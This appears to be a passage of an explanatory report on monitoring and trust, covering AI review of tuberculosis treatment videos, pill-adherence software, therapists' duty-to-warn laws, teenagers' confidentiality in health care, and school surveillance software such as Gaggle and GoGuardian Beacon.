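Treatment succeeded for 96.2% of patients with the software and 95.3% without it. The clinics recorded 150 of the 158 patients in the AI group as taking at least 90% of their doses, and 146 of the 149 in the earlier group. Neither difference was statistically significant. Fewer patients in the AI group stopped their medicine for three days or more without medical advice (5, compared with 11), but this difference could also be due to chance.

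The study was too small to rule out modest effects, and the treatment success rate was already above 95%, which left little room for improvement. Still, the results make it harder to argue that the old leniency was dangerous. Health workers had approved all 22,635 videos from the earlier group, and nearly all the patients in that group completed treatment successfully.

The adherence figures also depend heavily on what patients said. Based on the published upload rates, patients in the AI group sent at most about 78% of the videos they were supposed to, and the software approved 71% of those it received, so it confirmed at most about 56% of doses. Most of the rest were recorded because patients told a health worker on the phone that they had taken them, much like the manual doses in 99DOTS. The final record still counts doses leniently, even though the software is stricter than the people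 it replaced.

The share of patients who reported side effects or other adverse events did rise sharply, from 35.6% to 67.7%. Guo and colleagues think this was because the alerts led to more phone calls, in which health workers could ask how patients were. Video patients also reported more adverse events in the English trial, where observers asked them to report problems after every clip. Of the 112 video patients, 32 reported adverse events, compared with 15 of the 114 on DOT.

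The explanation is plausible, but the before-and-after design can't confirm it. Reporting may have been rising anyway, since only 25.5% of Nanshan's video patients had reported adverse events in the 2020 study. It is also unclear whether the extra reports led to better treatment. If the calls explain the rise, the software's mistakes may have helped, because a health worker who phones about a good video can still learn that the patient feels sick. But a clinic could phone its patients regularly without using AI to decide when.

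### Earlier attempts to automate the watching

An earlier model from Uganda showed how hard it is to recognise faulty videos. Sekandi, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Application of Artificial Intelligence to the Monitoring of Medication Adherence*, started with 861 videos from 51 tuberculosis patients. They kept only the 497 that were clear enough for three reviewers to agree on, of which 405 showed the patient taking medicine and 92 did not.

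The four versions of the model correctly recognised 93% to 96% of the videos that showed medicine-taking, but at best 55% of those that didn't. Labelling every video as showing medicine-taking would have been right for 81% of them. The researchers also made the task easier than it would be in a clinic by removing unclear videos, which are the ones health workers most need help with.

The New York company AiCure had been selling a similar service for drug trials since at least 2012. Its app uses a phone's camera to identify the person and the pill and to confirm that the person swallows it. Human reviewers then check some of the videos. AiCure has a commercial interest in showing that people deceive researchers and that its software catches them.

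The best-known figures on such deception come from an analysis of data from AiCure's platform by the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development. *Taking Stock of Intentional Dose Non-Adherence* (Getz, 2020) covers 257,672 doses that 2,796 volunteers were due to take in 23 trials, mostly of drugs for neurological, psychiatric and muscle conditions. Although they were being watched, 48% of the volunteers deliberately skipped at least one dose. These skipped doses made up only 4% of the total, and about 5% of volunteers accounted for many of them, deliberately skipping more than a third of their doses.

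The 48% figure is a poor measure of how many people are deceptive, because it counts anyone with at least one dose labelled as deliberately skipped, and small labelling errors add up. The average volunteer had 92 doses. If reviewers mislabelled seven doses in every thousand, and the errors fell at random, about 48% of people with 92 doses would have at least one wrongly marked as deliberately skipped. There is no evidence that the reviewers made that many errors, and random errors can't explain the volunteers who skipped a third of their doses.

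The reviewers also had to judge people's intentions from video. *Accuracy of machine learning-based prediction of medication adherence in clinical research* (Koesmahargyo, Abbas and colleagues, 2020), whose authors all worked for AiCure, describes two kinds of warning. A red alert means there was strong visual evidence that someone deliberately avoided a dose, and an orange alert means suspicious behaviour without such confirmation. Both lowered the person's adherence score in the paper's analysis, so a patient who fumbled with the phone could lose credit for a dose they took.

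Blood tests provide a more independent check. Bain, Shafner and colleagues (2017) used them in a schizophrenia drug trial, reported in *Use of a Novel Artificial Intelligence Platform on Mobile Devices*. The team included employees of AiCure and of AbbVie, the drug company that ran the trial. Average adherence, measured by whether the drug was in the blood, was 89.7% among patients who used the app and 71.9% among those staff were supposed to observe three times a week. But the patients chose their own method, the comparison included only 43 of them, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −2 to 38 percentage points.

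The app's adherence scores correlated only weakly with the blood tests (0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match). The researchers attributed this partly to the small number of blood samples and to missing app data for patients who joined late. Patients the app flagged as suspicious did have lower adherence by the blood measure (79%, compared with 96% for the others), so the flags were somewhat informative.

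These drug-trial volunteers may have been taking a placebo or a drug that didn't work, whereas tuberculosis patients have a strong reason to take a medicine that usually cures them. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 48% figure to a clinic in Shenzhen.

AiCure's software has also been tried in tuberculosis care. *Cost-effectiveness of artificial intelligence monitoring for active tuberculosis treatment* modeled the costs using results from 43 patients in Los Angeles County and 71 earlier patients on directly observed therapy (DOT). It estimated that treatment cost $2,668 per patient with the software and $4,894 with DOT. That saving is probably most of the software's appeal to a health department, whatever its effect on deception.

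Some researchers have combined the software with payments. *Youth Ending the HIV Epidemic (YEHE)*, the protocol for a pilot study of young adults with HIV, describes using AiCure's app to observe doses and keep a running total of each person's earnings. A stricter check makes it harder to earn money by pretending to take a pill, but if payment depends on the software's decision, a patient who took the pill can lose money when the software wrongly rejects the video.

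### Trust, tolerance and neglect

A clinic can be lenient because it trusts a patient or because nobody is paying attention. The English case managers who let patients take some doses alone had decided to trust them. In Nanshan's old DOT programme, staff let several patients who refused to come every day take their pills at home, perhaps mainly to keep them in treatment. Both decisions gave patients some say in how to manage their own treatment, which resembles the discretion in Baier's account of trust.

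Approving 22,635 videos in a row is harder to see as trust. The health workers were overstretched and paid for high adherence, and they approved every patient's videos alike, so they would also have approved those of a patient who had stopped swallowing the pills, perhaps because of side effects. A stricter reviewer might be the first to notice that something was wrong with that patient's treatment.

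Some of the leniency was also sensible, as when a worker saw someone swallow their pills and ignored the missing first step. Workers may have watched many of the videos, since the typical review lasted about 17 seconds and the videos had earlier run for 10 to 30 seconds. The software applies the rule every time, so a patient now gets a phone call for a harmless shortcut that workers used to overlook.

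The study offers only indirect evidence on whether this damaged the relationship. Guo and colleagues write that prompt follow-up strengthens patients' trust, but they did not ask patients about their trust or compare health workers' satisfaction with the two systems. Patients uploaded about the same share of their videos as before and reported more side effects, neither of which suggests that they were withdrawing. But the study did not separately measure whether they also became more honest about missed doses.

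Patients in the AI group sent an average of 117 videos each, compared with 152 in the earlier group. Both groups sent similar shares of the videos they were supposed to send, so the AI group must have been asked for fewer, perhaps because they spent less time in the video scheme. Guo and colleagues don't explain the difference, so it's unclear whether the software had anything to do with it.

Studies elsewhere show that people can form good relationships over video, but none of them tested a stricter reviewer. In *Home Videophones Improve Direct Observation in Tuberculosis Treatment*, an Australian study, patients and nurses developed a rapport through live calls. Those patients could talk to a nurse, which isn't possible when software checks a recording. Burzynski and colleagues note that patients get social support from in-person visits, and suggest adding some live calls for people who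 send recordings.

The review *Artificial Intelligence Solutions to Increase Medication Adherence in Patients With Non-communicable Diseases* describes a trial of an AI app for stroke patients, in which 83% of patients rated the app "extremely good" both for managing their medicine and for improving the doctor–patient relationship. But the trial had only 28 patients and lasted 12 weeks. Because its comparison group had no daily monitoring, it can't show how patients feel when software replaces a person who used to approve everything. Experiments on algorithmic observers, discussed later, address part of that question.

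How the health worker starts the phone call probably matters a lot. About 85% of the alerts in the Shenzhen test were for either a valid video or one in which the patient swallowed the pills without showing them first. A worker who treats each alert as a suspected lie will usually be accusing someone who seems to have taken their medicine. If the worker instead starts by asking how the treatment is going, they can still find out about a missed dose and may also hear about side effects.

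To test whether the software adds anything to those conversations, researchers could randomly assign some patients to get calls when the software flags a video, and others to get the same number of calls at random times. Urine tests would show whether patients were taking their medicine, and comparing the results with patients' own accounts would show how openly they admitted lapses. If both groups did equally well, the clinic could keep the calls and stop asking for a video every day.

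## Confidentiality in therapy and adolescent medicine

Research on therapy and adolescent medicine provides better evidence about concealment than studies of pill monitors, which offer little. In these settings, the observer is a trusted professional who learns only what the patient chooses to say and may have to pass it on to a parent, the police or a possible victim.

### The Tarasoff rulings

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told Lawrence Moore, a psychologist at the university's hospital, that he was going to kill a young woman when she returned from Brazil. He didn't name her, but it was easy to work out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to help commit Poddar to a mental hospital. Officers detained him, decided he was rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then ordered staff not to pursue the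 commitment. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

This account is the parents' version, as set out in the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). The court first ruled in 1974 that therapists have a duty to warn people whom their patients endanger. After rehearing the case, it widened this into a duty to take reasonable care to protect the victim, such as by warning her or telling the police. The ruling allowed the parents to sue but did not decide whether the therapists had been negligent.

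Johnson, Persad and Sisti (2014) add in *The Tarasoff Rule* that Poddar broke off contact with his therapist about two months before the killing, roughly when the police detained him. The timing alone can't show that the detention drove him away, but if it did, the report to the police ended his treatment without protecting Tarasoff.

Professional bodies told the court that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The court replied that unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save. It also noted that courts elsewhere had held doctors liable for failing to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease. But it did not want therapists to report threats routinely, since patients carry out few of the many threats they make. It also told therapists to disclose as little as they could.

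Justice Clark, dissenting, predicted that some people would avoid treatment, that others would withhold what the therapist needed to know, and that treatment would fail once a therapist had broken a patient's trust. He expected "a net increase in violence". He also feared that therapists would commit more patients to hospital to protect themselves. He cited an estimate that psychiatrists already confined as many as twenty harmless people for every one who would become violent, which is a positive predictive value of about 5%.

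### Where therapists must warn, and where they may

Other states responded to the California ruling in different ways. According to Johnson and colleagues, 33 states require therapists to warn or protect, 23 by statute and 10 through court rulings. Another 11 permit a warning, so therapists who break confidentiality over a threat are protected from a lawsuit, but they may also say nothing. Six states give no guidance, so therapists there risk a lawsuit whether or not they give a warning.

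The mandatory laws usually apply only to serious threats against someone identifiable. Arizona's, for example, applies only when a patient explicitly threatens imminent serious harm and appears to have the intent and ability to carry it out.

California has since moved away from compulsory warnings. *No duty to warn in California* (2014) explains that since 2013 therapists have had only a duty to protect. A therapist who warns the victim and the police is immune from liability, but one who thinks a warning would make the patient more dangerous can protect the victim in another way. However, Seroussi and Leong, two Los Angeles psychiatrists, point out that a law meant to keep guns from dangerous patients now requires therapists to notify the police anyway.

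### Did the laws lead to more killings?

The differences between states make it possible to test Clark's prediction. In *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, the economist Griffin Edwards (2011) used death certificates from 1981 to 2003 to compare each state's homicide rate before and after its law changed. The analysis covered 1,114 observations, each for one state in one year. It adjusted for nationwide changes in each year, each state's own trend, and factors such as unemployment, police spending and other crime.

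The table converts the estimates into percentages, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Type of law | Change in homicide rate (95% interval) |
|---|---:|
| Mandatory, counted from the year it passed | +6% (0% to +12%) |
| Mandatory, counted from its first full year | +5% (+1% to +9%) |
| Permissive, counted from the year it passed | 0% (−10% to +11%) |
| Permissive, counted from its first full year | +1% (−9% to +13%) |

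Edwards concludes that mandatory laws raise homicides by 5%, or about four deaths a year per million people. Some of the checks support this. Killings by people the victim knew rose by 10% to 13%, as expected if the duty mostly concerns victims the patient can identify. Homicides were not already rising in the two years before the laws, and the laws had no consistent effect on robbery, larceny or car theft.

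The size of the effect is harder to believe. Edwards cites a British estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the American share is similar, killings by this group would have to rise by half to raise total homicides by 5%. Some of the increase could come from people whom the laws kept out of treatment, but it would still be a very large response to a rule that many patients may never have thought about.

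Crack cocaine is a plausible alternative explanation. Edwards lists 26 states that acquired a mandatory duty during the study period, 18 of them between 1985 and 1991, when crack was spreading. The method accounts for a nationwide rise in violence, but crack reached states at different times, and Edwards could measure it only roughly, through cocaine arrests and drug deaths. California contributes nothing to the main estimate because its duty predates the data. Econometricians have since shown that this method can mislead when states adopt a law in different years and its effect changes over time, because early adopters become part of the comparison group for later ones.

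One of Edwards's own results conflicts with the main finding. In four states, courts had only indicated that they would impose a duty if the right case came up. If therapists and patients respond to the law, these states should show a smaller increase in killings, or none. Instead, killings by non-strangers were about 16% lower after the courts said this, and the confidence interval excludes zero. With only four states, the drop probably reflects something else that was happening there, but the main result could also reflect other changes in the states it covers.

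How states are classified also matters. Johnson and colleagues describe another survey that counted only 27 mandatory states, partly because it treated states like these four as having no guidance. One of the checks is unusable as printed because the main table for manslaughter repeats nearly all the figures from the homicide table, apparently by mistake.

Edwards suggests that states could reduce homicides by making their laws permissive, but a 5% increase in homicides is well within the confidence interval for permissive laws, so the study doesn't show that they are safer.

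It also doesn't show why homicides might rise. Patients may hide violent thoughts, or therapists may turn away risky patients, but Edwards did not test these explanations. In surveys that Edwards cites, 25% of therapists in 1978 said patients had become more reluctant to discuss violence, and 60% in 1993 thought patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive matters. But as Edwards acknowledges, therapists have a reason to exaggerate the harm done by a law that exposes them to lawsuits.

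Nobody appears to have published an independent replication. A second study by Edwards, *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide* (2013), found that teenage suicides rose by about 9% in states with these laws but adult suicides did not. This fits the idea that teenagers are especially wary of being reported. But adults commit most homicides, and if the laws had also made them hide their troubles from therapists, one might expect some effect on adult suicides. Clark's prediction may be right, but these studies are too fragile to settle it.

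### What teenagers say they would do

Experiments with teenagers test concealment more directly, because researchers can change what a doctor promises and keep everything else the same. In *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information*, Ford and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned 562 pupils at three Californian high schools to hear a recorded appointment in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or didn't mention it. The pupils then answered an anonymous questionnaire.

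Pupils who heard the doctor promise confidentiality, either completely or with exceptions, were modestly more willing to discuss sex, drugs or mental health (46.5%) than those who heard no promise (39%). The promise had more effect on whether they would return: 72% would go back to the doctor who promised complete confidentiality, 62% to the one who named exceptions, and 53% to the one who didn't mention confidentiality.

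The 62% is the most useful figure because doctors can't honestly promise complete confidentiality. Explaining the exceptions discouraged some pupils but still seemed better than saying nothing about confidentiality. That advantage is uncertain, because a rough calculation gives an interval from 1 percentage point worse to 19 points better.

Reddy and colleagues (2002), in *Effect of mandatory parental notification on adolescent girls' use of sexual health care services*, surveyed 950 girls under 18 who were already using Planned Parenthood family planning clinics in Wisconsin. In spring 1999, they asked girls at all 33 clinics what they would do if the clinic had to tell their parents that they were seeking prescribed contraceptives. About 59% said they would stop using some or all of the clinic's sexual health services, or delay testing or treatment for sexually transmitted infections.

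Eleven percent of the girls said they would delay or give up tests or treatment for infections, even though the survey had made clear that parents would be told only about contraceptives. A school that monitors pupils' writing only for threats could have the same problem if pupils assume that it reports everything.

In *Adolescents' reports of parental knowledge of adolescents' use of sexual health services*, Jones, Purcell and colleagues (2005) surveyed more than 1,500 girls at clinics in 33 states. Among girls whose parents knew about their clinic visits, 79% said they would keep coming for contraceptives if parental notification became compulsory, compared with 29.5% of those whose parents didn't know. A quarter of the girls who hadn't discussed their visit with their parents said they would have unsafe sex in that case, according to the Guttmacher Institute, which ran the survey and supports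 access to contraception.

This is awkward for any reporting scheme, because only parents who don't already know would learn something from a report, and most of their daughters would stay away.

### What teenagers actually did

All these answers are statements of intention. A girl who says she would never come back may well return when she needs contraceptives, and she may also be using the survey to object to a rule she dislikes. The evidence on actual behaviour is less clear-cut.

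Texas has required parental consent for state-funded birth control since 2003. Earlier researchers had predicted a large rise in pregnancies, based on what minors said in surveys they would do. Girma and Paton (2013), in *Does Parental Consent for Birth Control Affect Underage Pregnancy Rates?*, tested the prediction by comparing counties with and without state-funded clinics, and found no large rise. Some girls may have accepted their parents' involvement, and others may have found contraceptives elsewhere. The result is a good reason not to treat the survey percentages as forecasts, though it doesn't show that girls kept going to the clinics.

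Some teenagers do seem to have stayed away. Texan clinics funded by the federal Title X programme could give minors contraceptives in confidence, and Medical Xpress (2020) reported a study that found clinics consistently saw fewer adolescents after losing the funding. A clinic worker told News From The States that when teenagers see a programme get worse, "they tend to stay away. And they spread the word." But losing money can harm a clinic in other ways, so the drop can't all be attributed to the loss of confidentiality.

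A consent rule is also harder on a teenager than a report, because a parent has to agree and someone has to handle the paperwork. *Confidential Contraception for Minors Is Harder to Obtain Than Ever* describes a Texan girl who left a Title X clinic because staff wrongly asked for information she didn't have with her, and who still hadn't returned when researchers interviewed her.

More recently, teenagers in states with parental involvement laws have increasingly sought abortion pills online, according to a study reported in Ms. Magazine's *Teens Avoid Coercive Parental Involvement Laws by Using Telehealth Abortion Services* (2026). In these states, a minor who doesn't want to involve her parents must persuade a judge that she is mature enough to decide or that an abortion is in her best interest. Adults have turned to online services too, so the trend doesn't measure the effect of the laws.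 But if teenagers can get treatment elsewhere, a fall in clinic visits no longer means that they went without it, and the parents whom the laws were meant to involve may never find out.

### The case for reporting

The best argument for reporting is that it can save a victim. Tarasoff did not know she was in danger, and the people who knew could have told her. The court described an earlier case in which the Veterans Administration found work on a farm for a mental patient without telling the farmer about his background. The farmer let him come and go freely, and the patient borrowed a car, drove to his wife's home and killed her.

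Children may be even less able to protect themselves. Johnson and colleagues describe a case in which few people would put confidentiality first. A psychiatrist training a resident in child psychiatry knew that the resident had paedophilia. A federal court ruled that the psychiatrist could have a duty to warn in order to protect the resident's future patients, although state law permitted warnings without requiring them.

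Confidential care for minors can also conflict with parents' legal rights. A federal appeals court ruled that the government violated a Texas father's right under state law to decide on his children's medical care when it let Title X clinics treat minors in confidence (The 19th, 2024). He had not shown that any of his daughters had been to such a clinic. His claim didn't depend on whether telling parents leads to better health, so evidence that girls avoid clinics that tell their parents wouldn't refute it.

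The lives that warnings save are difficult to count because prevented murders leave no record. Guina, Dornfeld and Pinals (2022), in *A 20‐year follow‐up survey of police officers' experience with Tarasoff warnings*, note that little is known about what happens after a clinician warns the police. In the Tarasoff case, police responded to the psychologist Moore's report by briefly detaining his patient, who promised to stay away from Tarasoff but later killed her. A duty to report therefore doesn't guarantee that the recipient will do anything useful.

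Warnings don't always damage the relationship with the patient either. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which therapists reported that a warning had a good effect on the relationship, or none, if they had discussed it with the patient beforehand, and did harm if they had not. These were the therapists' own accounts, and they may have found it easier to raise the subject with patients who already trusted them. Still, Johnson and colleagues' advice seems sensible. The therapist should first find out whether the patient means the threat, explain that a sincere one will have to be reported, and continue the counselling.

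This is conditional confidentiality, in which the patient knows before or during the conversation what the therapist would have to report. It meets Baier's test better than a secret rule does, because the patient can use that knowledge to decide whether to keep talking. But it also lets patients hide the information the rule is meant to uncover. Chatbot companies face the same problem when they publish their reporting rules.

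Ford and colleagues called for research into how doctors can explain the limits of confidentiality without putting teenagers off. *A Matter of Trust*, a paper on confidentiality in treating children and adolescents, reports that even briefly discussing confidentiality with young patients seems to make them more willing to raise sensitive subjects, although they often remain unsure what a doctor may tell their parents. In one study it cites, most adolescents had never discussed confidentiality with their mental health provider.

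## Software that watches pupils for signs of danger

A teenager can decide what to tell a doctor after hearing what the doctor would have to report, but school monitoring software also picks up things pupils never meant an adult to see, such as searches, diaries and deleted drafts. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, surveyed Americans about the previous school year for *Hand in Hand*, published in October 2025. Of 806 teachers, 89% said their school monitored pupils' online activity, as did 87% of 1,030 pupils aged roughly 14 to 18. Only 50% of 1,018 parents said so, and another 25% weren't sure. The survey counted just recording when a pupil logs in as monitoring, so not all of these schools are looking for signs of danger.

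### From the keyboard to the alert

Schools have long used web filters, which block certain pages. Monitoring software goes further by linking worrying material to a named pupil and sending it to staff. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell this software. Some install it on school laptops or in the browser. Others connect to the pupil's school account with Google or Microsoft, so they can also monitor the pupil on a home computer. Twelve of the 14 monitor pupils around the clock.

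Early products looked for keywords. According to Axios' *Schools turn to AI to monitor students' mental health* (2018), keyword searches produced thousands of irrelevant alerts for GoGuardian, so the company added AI to improve accuracy. Ten of the 14 companies told customers in 2024 that AI did their flagging. In September 2025, GoGuardian (2025) announced that Beacon, its suicide-prevention product, now also covers what pupils type to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. What a pupil confides to a chatbot on a school laptop may therefore trigger an alert to the school, whatever the chatbot's own company does.

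Reporters have described Gaggle's process in the most detail. A machine-learning system scans what pupils write or search for on school devices, and on their own devices when they log in to a school account. When it detects a possible sign of self-harm, bullying or violence, it sends a screenshot to Gaggle's human reviewers. If they think the problem may be serious, they alert the school.

O'Daffer and colleagues found only six companies whose websites mentioned human review, including Lightspeed, which combines it with AI. Gaggle also uses human reviewers but was not one of the six, so the websites are an incomplete guide. Where a company has no human review, the first person to judge whether a pupil is joking may be a head teacher who gets many alerts by phone.

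The software can also capture words that a pupil never sends. Dunn (2026), in *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron*, describes a boy in Marana, Arizona, who was drafting an email at home to his teacher about a bad grade. He typed a joke about shooting up the school if he didn't get a better grade, read it aloud to his mother and deleted it. The principal phoned her within the hour, and the school suspended him despite his spotless record. The family sued, and the case was still before a trial court in September 2026. Dunn, who plainly sides with the boy, argues that he showed the restraint a school should want to teach.

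### Who gets the call

During the school day, an alert usually goes to a principal or counsellor, who decides what to tell the family. A counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, said the district contacts parents immediately in about half of cases. Bark, another large provider, sends alerts to parents as well as schools, according to *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (2021).

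At night, Gaggle's staff phone school officials if they think a pupil is in imminent danger. If nobody answers, which is rare, they may ask the police to check on the pupil. Two of the 14 companies that O'Daffer and colleagues studied say their own staff respond to crises and can decide to call the police. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, interviewed dozens of school staff, parents and others for a 2023 report. They wrote in Time the following February that many schools automatically send suicide alerts to the police at weekends and in the holidays, when no staff are available to read them.

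A police officer who doesn't know a pupil has little to go on except the flagged words, and a frightened teenager may well see a visit from a uniformed officer as punishment. A school may still send the police because it thinks this is the fastest way to get help to the pupil.

In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 cases of involuntary hospitalisation, or about one for every seven alerts (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*). Some of those pupils may be alive because they were hospitalised. But a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember involuntary examinations as traumatic and unhelpful. The figures don't show how many of the 72 were in danger or whether they later trusted anyone at school with their feelings.

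### What the records contained

In March 2025 Claire Bryan of The Seattle Times and Sharon Lurye of the Associated Press published an investigation of Gaggle, and The Hechinger Report also ran the story. They had asked the Vancouver school district what kinds of writing triggered Gaggle's alerts. The district sent links to screenshots without realising that anyone with a link could open them. The reporters could read almost 3,500 documents that still had pupils' names on them.

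Pupils had written about depression, eating disorders, addiction and heartbreak. One had asked a search engine why her boyfriend hit her. The software had flagged over 1,000 documents for suicide risk and almost 800 for possible threats of violence. Many of the alerts were serious, but others concerned a silly chat between friends or an essay on the importance of consent.

At least six pupils had written about being gay or transgender, or struggling with their gender, in documents that school officials could then read. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a pupil being outed to an unsupportive family. Even if the alert was accurate, it may have made home less safe for that pupil.

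Gaggle has since made the links require a login after 72 hours. Before then, they still work without one because the people on call may have to open them on a phone at night. A school that wants a quick response to a crisis therefore accepts some risk to the privacy of every pupil the software flags.

Between October 2023 and October 2024, the software raised alerts about nearly 2,200 Vancouver pupils, about 10% of the district. At the district's arts school it flagged about one in four, perhaps because pupils there write more fiction and poetry. Bryn Foster, a pupil at the school, had to go to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene. She was glad that staff were being careful but thought it was "a bit much".

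### Why most alerts can be wrong

The monitoring software Gaggle sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. Lurye reports that officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 set off by homework. In one photography class, the software wrongly detected nudity and deleted pupils' pictures from their school accounts. The pupils could prove the mistake only because some of them had kept copies. The district later adjusted its settings to reduce false alerts.

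In the earlier invented example, 1 person in 100 was in danger and about 15% of the system's alerts were right. In the next example, also invented, only 1 person in 1,000 is in danger, but the software is less prone to false alarms. "Positive" again means in danger.

1. A district has 100,000 pupils, and 1 in 1,000 of them is in danger. That makes 100 pupils in danger and 99,900 who are not.
2. The software has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90 of the 100 and misses 10.
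3. It has a specificity of 99%, so it wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900, or 999 pupils.
4. The school gets 1,089 alerts, of which 90 are correct. That is a positive predictive value of about 8%.

Human review can make the alerts much more accurate. If reviewers dismissed nine in ten of the wrong alerts and none of the correct ones, the school would get about 190 alerts, nearly half of them correct. But a stranger would still have read the private writing of 999 pupils who were safe.

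The software also judges everything pupils write, rather than judging each pupil once as in the example. Suppose it flags one in every 10,000 harmless messages, and each pupil writes 1,000 messages a year. If the errors fall at random, nearly 10% of pupils will have at least one false alert by the end of the year. That is close to the share of Vancouver pupils who had an alert of any kind, though many of those alerts were serious.

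Real alerts should be right more often if the school is looking for unhappy pupils, because unhappiness is far more common than imminent danger. That may partly explain why Lawrence considered about a third of its alerts worth attention. Looking for unhappiness also makes it easier to claim success, because an alert that leads to a worthwhile conversation with a sad pupil counts as correct even if the pupil was never at risk of suicide.

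The harm a wrong alert does to a pupil's relationship with the school depends largely on what the adults do next. Chele Pierce, a Vancouver counsellor, sees even a false alarm as a chance to meet a pupil she doesn't know. That seems reasonable if the meeting is friendly and voluntary. But a pupil summoned to the principal's office learns that staff have been reading their work and found it suspicious. The software flagged Natasha Torkzaban, a Lawrence pupil, for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health", and she later joined a lawsuit against the district. Nobody seems to have measured how often a wrong alert makes a pupil less willing to ask for help.

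The worst outcomes Lurye describes came from how adults responded to words a pupil had actually written. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee, whose friends had been teasing her by calling her Mexican, joked in a school chat about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged it, and officers arrested her the same morning. Her mother says they strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. Her parents allege in a lawsuit that they could not speak to her until the next day. She told her mother afterwards that she had thought her parents hated her.

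Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had misused the product and should have treated the joke as "a teachable moment". But a Tennessee law passed that year requires schools to tell the police immediately about any threat of mass violence against a school. Where such a law applies, a school that gets more alerts will probably make more reports to the police, whatever the company intended.

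The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hidden Harms* (2022) argued that monitoring "starts with student safety but ends with discipline". In the group's 2025 survey, respondents still commonly complained of pupils getting into trouble, having contact with the police and being outed, though no more than the year before. The survey doesn't show how many pupils are affected, because respondents could report something that had happened to anyone at their school, so many people could report the same arrest.

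### Whether monitoring prevents suicide

In its 2023 review, RAND found only "scant evidence" of the software's benefits or risks. No study had followed up flagged pupils to see whether they were at risk, or counted the pupils at risk whom the software missed, so the products' sensitivity and specificity in ordinary use are unknown. In January 2025, the American Academy of Pediatrics also advised schools that there wasn't enough data to judge how well the software identifies pupils at risk.

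Lurye found that the companies don't publish their rates of false alerts, so outsiders can learn them only where a district keeps its own count. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which campaigns for free speech, has sued to find out how one district uses these systems.

*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* (2025), the main study of outcomes since then, compared youth suicide rates in 65 counties that had used Beacon continuously with those in 1,236 other counties. The rates were similar before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022 they were 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the difference remained statistically significant after adjustment for population and region.

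That would be a remarkable effect, and it deserves some suspicion. Schools chose whether to buy Beacon, and those that bought and kept it may also have hired counsellors or trained teachers. The comparison counties were probably not free of monitoring either, since 89% of teachers nationally reported it in 2022, and many of those counties' schools must have used a rival product. The study also measured suicide across whole counties, so if Beacon covered half of a county's young people and made no difference to the rest, suicides among those it covered would have to fall by about 53% to produce the result. The study itself describes its evidence of cause and effect as limited.

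GoGuardian is less careful in its marketing, where it claims that Beacon has "prevented an estimated 18,623 students from physical harm" since March 2020. According to a footnote, Beacon alerted schools to 18,623 pupils at risk of harm, so the company appears to count every pupil named in an alert as saved from harm. If only 8% of those alerts were correct, as in the example above, about 1,500 of the pupils would have been in danger, and some of them would have come to no harm even without the software.

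The company also cites Neosho, a district in Missouri. It says the district once had a youth suicide rate 30 times the national average, then had no suicides in four years of using Beacon. The district had started other community programmes at the same time. Suicides in a single district are also so rare that the number could fall by chance after a few terrible years.

Vancouver's latest contract with Gaggle costs $328,036 for three years, or about $5 a year for each of the district's roughly 22,000 pupils. The same money would pay for about one extra counsellor, who could not get to know 22,000 pupils, so the software might well be good value if it finds those who need help. But someone still has to help them, and Benjamin Boudreaux, one of the RAND researchers, said that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school with too few counsellors.

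The school district in Owasso, Oklahoma, shows how little alerts can achieve if adults don't act on what they learn. It received nearly 1,000 Gaggle alerts in the 2023–24 school year, 168 of them for harassment. That year a nonbinary pupil, Nex Benedict, died by suicide after relentless bullying. Federal investigators later found that the district had responded with "deliberate indifference" to reports of sexual harassment that some families had made directly to the school.

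### Pupils found and pupils silenced

School staff have good reasons to defend the software. CSBA's *New research explores the use of AI tools in identifying students* summarises RAND interviews in which staff and health care providers described alerts about pupils at imminent risk of suicide whom the school's other programmes would probably have missed. The Vancouver counsellor, who gets three or four alerts a month, said that families often don't know their child is in trouble and that an alert makes it possible to help. Officials in Lawrence credit Gaggle with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. These accounts are believable, but staff don't know how many pupils stopped writing in places the software monitors.

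The same Vancouver counsellor said Gaggle is good at catching suicide and self-harm, "but students find a workaround once they know they ...". The easiest workaround is presumably to use a phone. A pupil who moves a conversation about suicide from a school laptop to a phone is in as much danger as before, but the school no longer gets an alert about it.

When Zoe Reiland, a pupil in Owasso, learned about Gaggle, she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period. "I was too scared to be curious," she said. She avoided these searches although the school was not looking for them, much as the girls in Wisconsin said they would put off tests for infections even if only contraceptives would be reported.

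Secret monitoring may do more damage when pupils discover it. While Durham was trying out Gaggle, a teacher promised in good faith that an assignment about mental health would be confidential, but the software alerted school officials to something a pupil had disclosed in it. Glenn Thompson, a classmate, said that nobody in the class, including the teacher, knew about Gaggle, and called it "a horrible breach of security and trust". Most staff in Durham's surveys had found the software helpful, but the school board dropped it in 2023, partly because of the risk to pupils' relationships with adults.

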